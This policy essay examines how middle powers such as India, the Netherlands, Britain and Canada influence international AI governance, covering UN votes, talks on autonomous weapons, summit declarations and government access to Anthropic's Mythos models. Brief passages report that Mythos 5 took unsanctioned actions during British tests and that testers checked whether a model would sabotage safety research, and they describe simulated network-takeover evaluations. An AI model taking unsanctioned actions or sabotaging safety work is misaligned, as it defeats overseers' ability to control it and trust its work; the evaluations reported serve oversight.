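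On EconoTimes' figures, if 22 of the abstainers had voted no, the vote would have been a tie and the draft would have failed. Germany and the Netherlands were presumably among the 57, given the EU's position. But little depended on the outcome, so governments could abstain without much risk. The text leaves out military uses of AI, contains no enforceable commitments, and still had to go to the full Assembly in December.

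The Assembly can do more when it sets up institutions. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. The following February it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that two members are Chinese, and that Ukraine abstained because another is Russian. In a crisis, a majority could ask this panel to assess what had happened even if Washington objected, but it could not make an American company give the panel its server logs.

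### Why India departed from the majority

In committee, India was one of five states that voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, along with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia. The resolution expressed concern about these weapons and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Indian diplomats objected mainly to the forum. They have long argued that the weapons convention is the right place for the subject because it includes the main military powers, and that a second process in New York would duplicate its work. India had chaired the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018. The convention also works by consensus, so India can block rules it does not want.

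By 2024 India had stopped voting against the resolutions, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed that year's text. Stop Killer Robots noted in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* that the 2024 text still arranged talks in New York open to all states. The 2025 text put more weight on finishing the work in Geneva, according to the coalition's article on that year's vote. This may help explain why India no longer held back, although it had also become clear by then that opposition achieved nothing.

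India's reservations on military AI concern law. In *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN says that India supported the 2025 resolution as a whole but abstained on two of its paragraphs. India holds that armed conflict is governed by international humanitarian law, the law of war, and does not accept obligations under human rights law in such conflict. It also says that human rights law was outside the committee's subject.

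Whether the law of war or human rights law applies affects what a state must do after an AI system kills someone. The law of war allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters, whereas human rights law generally permits lethal force only as a last resort and expects the state to investigate deaths it causes. If an AI targeting system killed people on a contested border, a resolution calling for an inquiry under human rights law could lose India's vote. A text that referred only to the law of war might keep it. Before circulating a draft, a drafter can check India's published explanation to see which words would lose its support.

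### How consensus weakened the Geneva text

The Netherlands had more influence over the Geneva talks than its single vote gave it. In 2023 the convention's parties asked an expert group to write a set of elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The Dutch chair presented a "rolling text" from 2024 and revised it after each round. Brazil told the group in September 2025, on behalf of 42 states, that the text was good enough to begin negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

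The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called this an important step (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

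The convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to make the next decision. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Midway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Before the conference, the coalition had put worldwide support at 130 countries, with only about a dozen opposed, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The proposal would have passed easily in the General Assembly.

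Løvold describes how the draft grew weaker. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening somebody had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol", the convention's term for a binding set of rules. On Friday the draft became a "framework protocol", which few delegates could define. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the promise of a protocol and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

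At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Delegates heard that the Russian ambassador had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States had also pressed for weaker wording during the week.

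The final decision was to "elaborate" an agreement by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a significant achievement but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The process continues and keeps the main military powers involved, but any of them can stop it again in 2028.

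The nine middle powers did not act together. Germany was among 50 states that had called in October for a negotiating mandate with a strict timetable. Britain did not back that call, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The Netherlands had supplied the draft. A joint position might have helped with the wording, but the rule would still have allowed Russia to block an agreement.

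Frustrated states can also negotiate outside the convention. Canada did this for anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way would probably lack the same countries, and an agreement on restraint in an AI crisis would be of little use without the countries that build the models.

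Consensus would be a poor rule for deciding who caused an AI incident, because the state under suspicion could block the finding. It would work better later, when states negotiate restraint, because a government that has accepted a limit has less excuse for ignoring it.

### The military AI summit in A Coruña

The Netherlands started the summits on responsible military AI, and support from the great powers has fallen at each one since the first. In The Hague in February 2023, both the United States and China endorsed the closing text. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present did.

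The A Coruña declaration contains twenty non-binding principles. Among other things, its signatories affirm that humans remain responsible for AI-enabled weapons, and they favour clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. They also encourage one another to share information on how they oversee such systems, where national security allows.

Reuters named Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands among the signatories. It did not name India, which had also declined to endorse the texts of 2023 and 2024. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Every government would be safer if all of them accepted limits, but each fears falling behind if it accepts them and its rivals do not. The two strongest military powers refused to sign, which makes that fear more reasonable and may well have discouraged other governments from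 signing.

In a short guide for its personnel, the Royal Australian Air Force suggests that middle powers face a strategic choice because the United States and China have become less engaged. One option is to proceed without them, and the signatories could at least adopt common testing procedures for their own forces. However, the signatures of 35 other countries would not restrain the United States or China in a crisis between the two.

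### What New Delhi left out

Two weeks later, India collected more signatures for the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. The summit belonged to the same series as those at Bletchley and Paris. AFP reported that 86 countries had signed the declaration when India published it on 21 February. They included China, Canada and Germany, as well as the United States and Britain, which had both declined to sign the Paris declaration.

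The New Delhi declaration deals mostly with development, including access to computing power, skills, science, energy use and economic growth. It presents the benefits of AI as something all countries should share. It lists several voluntary projects, including the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and good practice. On safety, it calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and refers to voluntary measures led by industry.

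The declaration contains no binding commitment, no limit on what developers may build and no procedure for an AI incident. It does not repeat the warning in the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which both the United States and China signed, that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It also does not cover military AI. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a side session where speakers discussed an international centre for responding to AI incidents, but the declaration does not create one.

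The circumstances suggest that Indian negotiators left these things out to win the American signature, though this is hard to prove. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States would almost certainly have refused to sign a text with obligations in it, as it refused to sign the one in Paris. India also had other reasons to keep Washington content, since it joined Pax Silica during the summit week. China still signed the declaration.

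Critics fairly called the declaration too general to protect anybody. For crisis diplomacy, it matters more that Indian officials wrote a text on AI that both rivals accepted before the two had reopened their own dialogue. Those officials know which words each side refused. They have not shown that they can get both sides to accept a text that requires a concession from either of them.

### Tran's theory of technological swing states

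*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) is more hopeful about what states like India can do. Tran, of the London School of Economics, calls them "technological swing states". They have substantial technical and political capacity but can't impose rules on others, and they have not aligned exclusively with either the United States or China. Their influence comes from their position between the two rather than from a deciding vote in a council.

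Nobody fully understands how large AI models reach their outputs. Even someone with a model's complete weights may be unable to tell why it gave a certain answer. Tools meant to explain a model usually produce a plausible account after the event, and different tools can give contradictory accounts of the same output. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep their models secret. Tran therefore expects this opacity to last.

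Regulators then have to rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and incident reports. Tran compares this with medicine, where regulators have approved drugs on trial evidence without always knowing how they work. Authority passes to whoever runs the procedures others trust. Tran argues that because the United States and China can't verify each other's claims about AI, a capable state between them can do some of the certifying and translating.

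Staying ambiguous also helps middle powers such as India because they don't know which country's technology or rules will prevail, and a firm commitment is hard to undo. It keeps their options open and gives both great powers a reason to treat them well.

Tran illustrates three strategies with one country each:

- South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, while it depends on the United States for security. When Washington restricted chipmaking equipment from 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories.
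- Singapore aligns selectively, working with different partners on different subjects. Its strengths are data centres, undersea cables and published rules such as its Model AI Governance Framework of 2019. It can change these partnerships more easily than South Korea can move a factory.
- India tries to change how other governments define the problem. At the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, it moved the discussion of AI away from security and precaution and towards development and inclusion. Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

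Tran's method is qualitative. It traces events within each case and uses terms from network theory to describe who connects to whom, without measuring the connections. Tran acknowledges that three selected cases are only a first exploration, that the theory neglects bodies such as the EU, and that the states' influence may not have come from a deliberate strategy.

The evidence is uneven, but the New Delhi declaration of 2026 fits the Indian case well. While the summit was still being planned, Tran expected it to extend India's role, and the declaration did put development first. However, getting governments to adopt that wording is much easier than changing what they do.

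The Korean case is less convincing, because Washington may simply have wanted to avoid damaging chipmakers that American companies need. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also obtained American permission to keep supplying its factory in Nanjing, and nobody would call Taiwan ambiguous about China. Tran also notes that by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might withdraw the Korean waivers. A case of a state that hedged and lost influence would have tested the theory better than three relatively successful ones.

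### What ambiguity costs in a crisis

Tran uses "opacity" both for AI models that nobody can explain and for governments that do not reveal their intentions. Opaque models make a mediator more valuable as a reliable outside examiner, but the mediator is less reliable in that role if nobody knows what its government will do with the evidence.

Suppose that Beijing is deciding whether to give server logs to investigators in India. If India treats the logs even-handedly, Beijing gains *b*, because the investigators may clear it. If India passes them privately to Washington, Beijing loses *c*. Let *p* be the probability that Beijing assigns to even-handed treatment. Sharing the logs is worthwhile only if

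*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

In an ordinary trade negotiation, Beijing might lose about as much as it could gain, so it would need to be just over 50% confident in its partner. An ambiguous partner could meet that standard. But logs from a frontier model might reveal military secrets. If the loss were nine times the gain, Beijing would need to be more than 90% confident, and few governments that are deliberately ambiguous would meet that standard.

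Ambiguity is also harder for a state to maintain in a fast-moving crisis. Waiting is useful when a government can expect to learn more by next year, but when an AI agent is disabling payment systems, waiting a week amounts to a decision, and at least one side will probably see it as hostile.

The objection has limits. A government on the nine-seat council has some reason to stay ambiguous about its vote, since announcing it in advance would give away bargaining power, but it has much less reason to be ambiguous about evidence. India could publish rules on who may see logs from Indian data centres and still leave Washington and Beijing unsure how it would vote on a proposal.

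India's conduct after the invasion of Ukraine shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of hedging. It abstained in the Security Council in February 2022 and again in the General Assembly a few days later. In March, President Biden described its position as "somewhat shaky". For three years, hedging did India little harm. It bought large amounts of discounted Russian oil while expanding its technology cooperation with the United States. Then in August 2025 the Trump administration put an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods because of those purchases. It removed the tariff in February 2026, after saying that India had agreed to stop buying the oil.

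Hedging did not make India a mediator either. Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited both Moscow and Kyiv in the summer of 2024, but the UAE went on to arrange repeated prisoner exchanges. Like India, the UAE had abstained in the Security Council vote, but its sympathies mattered little because Russia and Ukraine could check the exchanges for themselves.

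## Britain and access to Claude Mythos

Checking what an AI model can do is harder than checking a prisoner exchange, because a government needs specialists, computing power and the model itself. Britain's AI Security Institute had the specialists and the computing power, and in April 2026 it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, according to Cavanaugh and Singer's *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026). Britain probably won that access through technical skill, but skill could not protect it, and by the end of September British testers had lost out twice through decisions Britain had no part in.

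### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave members of Project Glasswing access so they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. Chatham House counts twelve partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. US government agencies also had access.

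Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the project's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. In early June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of fourteen countries, including Canada, Germany, India, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Singapore, Qatar and the UAE are not on the list, though it is incomplete. Most of the new members provided critical infrastructure, so a bank or power company could have the model while its government did not.

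| Date in 2026 | Version | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 partners, US agencies and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Early June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No customers, after Washington barred foreign nationals |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Selected US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public worldwide |
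| September | Mythos 5.1 | A set of US organisations |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that pass a verification programme |
| November | Fable 5.2 | The public worldwide |

Fable is based on the same technology as Mythos but has stronger safeguards against misuse. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos. Ordinary access was much easier to get than in April, but it was still different from being able to test a model before anyone else uses it.

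### What the British testers found

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, nobody outside the company and its partners could tell how much of the alarm was justified. The AI Security Institute published its own results the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The institute used two kinds of test. One was the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a small target system and find a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level exercises. Mythos Preview completed them in 73% of its attempts.

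These exercises test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack links many steps together, so the institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

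Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result provides little evidence of whether it can attack industrial machinery.

The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones because they had no human defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

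In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Because ten attempts are a small sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88% on The Last Ones and from 7% to 65% on Cooling Tower. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no earlier model had completed it. If Britain used such scores in a dispute between governments, a government embarrassed by them would probably object that the sample was too small.

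The institute's evidence on long-term trends is more reliable. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that it has run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it can compare new models with old ones directly. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Capabilities would grow almost threefold in a year at the older rate and almost sixfold at the newer one. Mythos Preview was ahead of even the faster trend.

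Anthropic also benefited from the evaluation, because sceptics could dismiss the company's own warnings as advertising more easily than the findings of a government body that had run the tests itself. Britain could therefore offer its evaluation in return for access to the model.

### How the EU and financial regulators negotiated with Anthropic

The European Union had to negotiate for months. In early May Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the European Commission a new model that could find software flaws. The offer came in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's side of the discussions. Anthropic now risked looking less helpful than OpenAI to the officials who regulate both companies.

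Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco in late May to ask for access to Mythos. Any access would probably need the US government's approval, according to a person familiar with the plans cited in Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. Within days, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. The American export controls blocked ENISA's access before the two sides reached an agreement.

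ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, after a delay of several months. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. The EU has a far larger market than Britain and stricter AI laws, which probably helped it get an offer of access. In a fast-moving crisis, though, a delay that long would have made the access worthless.

Financial regulators asked for less and seem to have received it sooner. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among the G20 economies. At his request, Anthropic agreed in May to brief the board's members on the weaknesses that Mythos had exposed in the financial system, according to The Standard's *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*. Regulators could learn from a briefing which kinds of flaw to look for, but could not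 test the model or check what Anthropic told them.

FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks* lists the United States, China, Japan and Germany among the Board's members. Of the nine middle powers, all but Qatar and the UAE belong. If an AI agent were disabling payment systems, as in the earlier example, the Board would already connect the American and Chinese officials responsible for those systems. Bailey got the briefing through his position as chair, and a governor from a country with no AI testers could have made the same request as chair.

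### Washington takes over the decision

The export-control directive of 12 June disrupted all of these arrangements because Anthropic shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the same evening, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the technology news site The Stack, the company called the order a "misunderstanding" and said the government had cited a possible way around the models' safeguards that worked only in narrow circumstances.

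Despite Britain's special access, the controls cut off the AI Security Institute too, Coleman and Lawrence write in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. Britain was not singled out, as some analysts at the US National Security Agency also lost the model, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Legion, a legal AI company with software developers in Canada, went to court over the disruption, SC Magazine UK reports.

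Two and a half weeks later the government lifted the controls. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting foreign testing institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a global AI crisis, because it weakens the evidence and cooperation governments would need. The objection is sound if the crisis crosses borders. An American official worried about theft might answer that each additional organisation with access increases the risk that the model could leak.

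After June, companies and officials disagreed about who controlled access. In July CNBC's sources said that the administration now decided which partners could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Quartz (2026) reported a White House official's reply that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". That may have been formally correct, but Anthropic had good reason to treat government requests as orders. The government had just shut down Anthropic's two newest models, and the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a security risk.

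Britain was left out again on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the AI Security Institute, although it had given it to comparable American organisations. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A spokesperson told IT Pro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the week before.

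That reassurance did not last the month. On 22 September Prime Minister Andy Burnham met President Trump in New York. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report. An American official explained the request by saying "they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the models that the two companies launched on the day of the New York meeting.

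The administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Developers could again give Britain early access without displeasing Washington, but they were not required to. Meanwhile, the British government prepared to call for tougher security measures and international regulation, as Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

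The AI Security Institute and Anthropic stayed in working contact despite this. They separately investigated why Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during British tests in July, and the institute published its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

### What Britain had that others lacked

The British government invested early, putting £100 million into an AI taskforce in 2023 and turning it into a permanent body, now the AI Security Institute, that November, around the time of the Bletchley summit. By February 2024 the institute had recruited senior people from Google DeepMind and Oxford, added 23 researchers and begun testing models before their release. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and priority access to the country's publicly funded AI supercomputers. Canada set up its institute in late 2024 with C$50 million for five years,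 or less than £6 million a year.

The money matters partly because good testers could earn far more at a developer, and because tests use a lot of computing power, as those 100-million-token attempts show. Test designers also need experience with earlier models to know what would be difficult for a new one. A government that began hiring after the Mythos announcement could not have produced a comparable evaluation within weeks.

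The institute also had working relationships with developers. Besides running cyber tests with Anthropic, the AI Security Institute says it examined early versions of Mythos Preview to see whether the model would sabotage safety research it had been asked to carry out. But developers cooperate voluntarily. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that after the incident in July, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation.

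Other countries might have benefited from Britain's position through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and the Netherlands took part through the EU. China, India, Qatar, Switzerland and the UAE were not founding members.

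The network's members compare test methods and have run joint tests, but the network cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and members don't have to share their access with each other. Chatham House's June article describes it as a loose group not designed for political action, and proposes turning it into a channel for sharing warnings and supporting response teams across borders. American membership would help with that, but it also makes the network an unlikely place for other members to coordinate against an American decision.

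Britain also tried a smaller group, saying in April 2026 that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. There is little public sign that the four bargained together afterwards. The Commission negotiated over ENISA's access on behalf of the EU. A photograph in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* shows Emmanuel Macron meeting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the sidelines of the G7 summit in Evian. All four countries belong to the G7, where governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the best models. This would have suited them, but Washington would have decided who counted as trusted.

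### Whether technical skill buys a seat at the table

The events of April suggest that it does. Britain's alliance with the United States cannot fully explain its early access, because Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the same intelligence partnership and had to wait until June. Britain differed in having a testing body that Anthropic already knew and whose judgement others would believe.

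The institute lost access in September, although it was at least as capable then as in April. Skill may have been necessary for Britain's early access, but it was clearly not enough. The Next Web quoted Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute as calling any British AI strategy "unserious" if it relied on the AI Security Institute for more than another two years. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

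The United States also needs British testers less than it did. Its own testing body signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May and updated those with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the British institute has more capacity overall than the American one. American officials could therefore lose useful information by excluding it. This may have helped Britain's case in October, although neither government has explained the reversal.

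Parliament could try to strengthen Britain's bargaining position by requiring developers to submit models before selling them in Britain. A company could then no longer refuse simply because it preferred to. But if the US government forbade a company to share its model, the company would face the same kind of conflict that the MATCH Act could create for ASML. It could obey both governments only by staying out of the British market, and most American developers would probably do that rather than defy their own government.

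Coleman and Lawrence suggest that Britain offer favourable terms to American developers, who are short of sites and electricity for data centres, in return for guaranteed access. The companies would then have money invested in Britain and a reason to lobby Washington on its behalf. However, Coleman and Lawrence cite an estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in the United States, mostly because it must wait ten months longer for a grid connection. A contract with Anthropic also would not have stopped the directive of 12 June. At most, it could make Washington's next restriction more expensive for American companies.

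### Whether Beijing would accept a British tester

Britain's closeness to the United States is a drawback for a backchannel host, and it also gives China a reason to doubt what British testers report. The AI Security Institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Chinese officials might reasonably assume that anything they gave the institute would soon reach Washington.

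Coleman and Lawrence think Britain could still be useful to both the United States and China. If the two countries ever agreed to slow AI development, each would want to verify that the other wasn't secretly training new models or hiding chips, and Britain could supply the equipment and expertise to check. They also see an opportunity for Britain in biosecurity, where they believe American and Chinese concerns about AI overlap.

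Beijing would have more reason to believe a British finding that blamed an American model than one that cleared it. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that an American model caused an incident. If a neutral tester who is right nine times out of ten clears the model, Beijing should lower its estimate to 10%. Now suppose the tester is British and equally skilled, but Beijing sees an even chance that Britain would clear an American model whatever the evidence. If the British tester clears the model, Beijing should lower its estimate only to about 37%. If the British tester blames the model, Beijing should raise its estimate to 90%, as it would with the neutral tester, because a bias towards the United States would never produce that result.

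A British finding would therefore be most useful to Beijing if it embarrassed Washington. The institute has shown it will publish unwelcome results about American companies' models, and even about failures in its own tests. But it can examine a closed American model only if the developer and Washington allow it, and they would have most reason to refuse when the model appeared to be at fault. China could likewise block tests of its closed models, but not of the open-weight models that British testers can download.

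The three governments could settle some of this before a crisis. The United States could promise that the institute would keep access to any model under suspicion until it had reported. China could name a second tester, perhaps from Singapore, to work beside the British and see the same evidence. Britain could let American and Chinese engineers take apart a sample of the measuring equipment before any was installed, so that neither side had to rely on Britain's good faith.

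## Canada and the plans for middle powers to act as a bloc

Britain was dealing alone with Washington and an American company when it lost early access to Mythos 5.1. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), had already warned in *'The Old Order is Not Coming Back'*, his speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January, that a state negotiating alone with a dominant power has to accept whatever it is offered and ends up competing with its own allies for favour. He wanted middle powers to act together.

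Canada has since invested in AI with its partners and joined Europe's supercomputer programme, but no known agreement obliges those partners to act together in an AI crisis. Researchers outside government have proposed bolder, conflicting plans. In one, middle powers would sign a binding treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every intellectual task. In another, they would help the United States stay ahead of China in the race to build it.

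### Carney's coalitions

Carney calls his method "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues. Canada works with one group of states on Ukraine and another on critical minerals. On AI it cooperates with like-minded democracies so that they will not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

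He argued that countries can share the cost of independence, and that if each builds its own "fortress", all of them will pay more and end up poorer. He also asked middle powers to apply the same standards to allies and rivals, which means criticising economic pressure from Washington as readily as pressure from Beijing.

Coalitions of this kind form quickly because members need to agree on only one subject. Just before the speech, Canada had concluded partnerships with China and Qatar, neither of which would fit in a club of democracies. The drawback is that members owe each other nothing on other subjects, so a great power can link issues, for instance by threatening a tariff on cars to break up a coalition on AI.

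### What Canada has agreed to

Canada's closest partner on AI is Germany. In February 2026 the two governments signed a declaration of intent and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance. In September they promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership on Canadian computing power.

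Both governments also support Cohere, a Toronto AI developer that is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026) reported on 29 October that Canada would become a shareholder. The investment could reach C$1.6 billion.

The next day Carney met the EU's leaders in Montreal. *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists more than twenty measures and separates the completed ones from those the two sides still have to negotiate. Canada has joined the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, the EU's shared supercomputer programme. According to McLauchlan's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (2026), the network has 14 supercomputers, and Canadians can now apply to use JUPITER, a very powerful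 one in Germany. Canada is also planning a public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million programme, but it has not yet chosen who will lead the project.

| Measure | Partner | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Technology Alliance | Germany | Declaration of intent |
| Funding for LawZero | Germany | Promise of up to C$300 million |
| Shared supercomputers | EU | Canada has joined |
| Digital trade agreement | EU | Negotiations concluded |
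| Horizon Europe research programme | EU | Negotiations to begin |
| Associate membership of the EU | EU | Both sides still have to decide what it means |
| Middle Power Charter | EU and others | Proposal by private experts |

The joint statement by Canada and the European Union (2026) is broader and vaguer. The leaders promise joint work on cloud services, computing, data and models, and closer consultation in the G7 and G20. They also want to develop an early-warning mechanism, but it is meant for threats to democratic institutions, such as foreign interference in elections. It would need new staff and new rules before it could handle a runaway AI agent.

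Canada's ties with Britain and India are looser. Canada's AI safety institute joined a British-led fund for research on controlling AI systems in July 2025. In November 2025 Canada, India and Australia announced a technology partnership that includes AI.

A group of Canadian foreign-policy experts proposed a Middle Power Charter, which they wanted Canada and the EU to outline in Montreal. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) compares it to the Atlantic Charter of 1941, in which Roosevelt and Churchill set out principles for the postwar world. Tapscott, a Canadian writer on technology, would add an alliance whose members share computing power and models, but can each still run their essential services if the alliance falls apart. Members would also license and inspect the most powerful systems. He concedes that they could not force American or Chinese laboratories to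 stop. Canada and the EU launched their Alliance for the Future instead, and no government appears to have adopted the charter.

Most of these measures concern industry and research. They could help Canada keep hospitals and banks running if an American supplier cut it off, but they don't give it a seat in talks between Washington and Beijing. They are also modest in scale. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) compares the C$2 billion the government committed to computing with the C$13 billion Meta is spending on a single data centre in Alberta. The same article cites critics who say nobody is in charge of coordinating national security across Canada's AI strategy. Without a coordinator, allies would have trouble reaching the right officials in Ottawa in the first hours of an incident.

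### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the researchers behind the treaty plan, examines what would happen without an international agreement to prevent dangerous AI. It treats access to AI capabilities as the factor that overwhelmingly decides the outcome. In its model, once AI does most AI research, the best system also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. Eventually the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power to overcome every rival.

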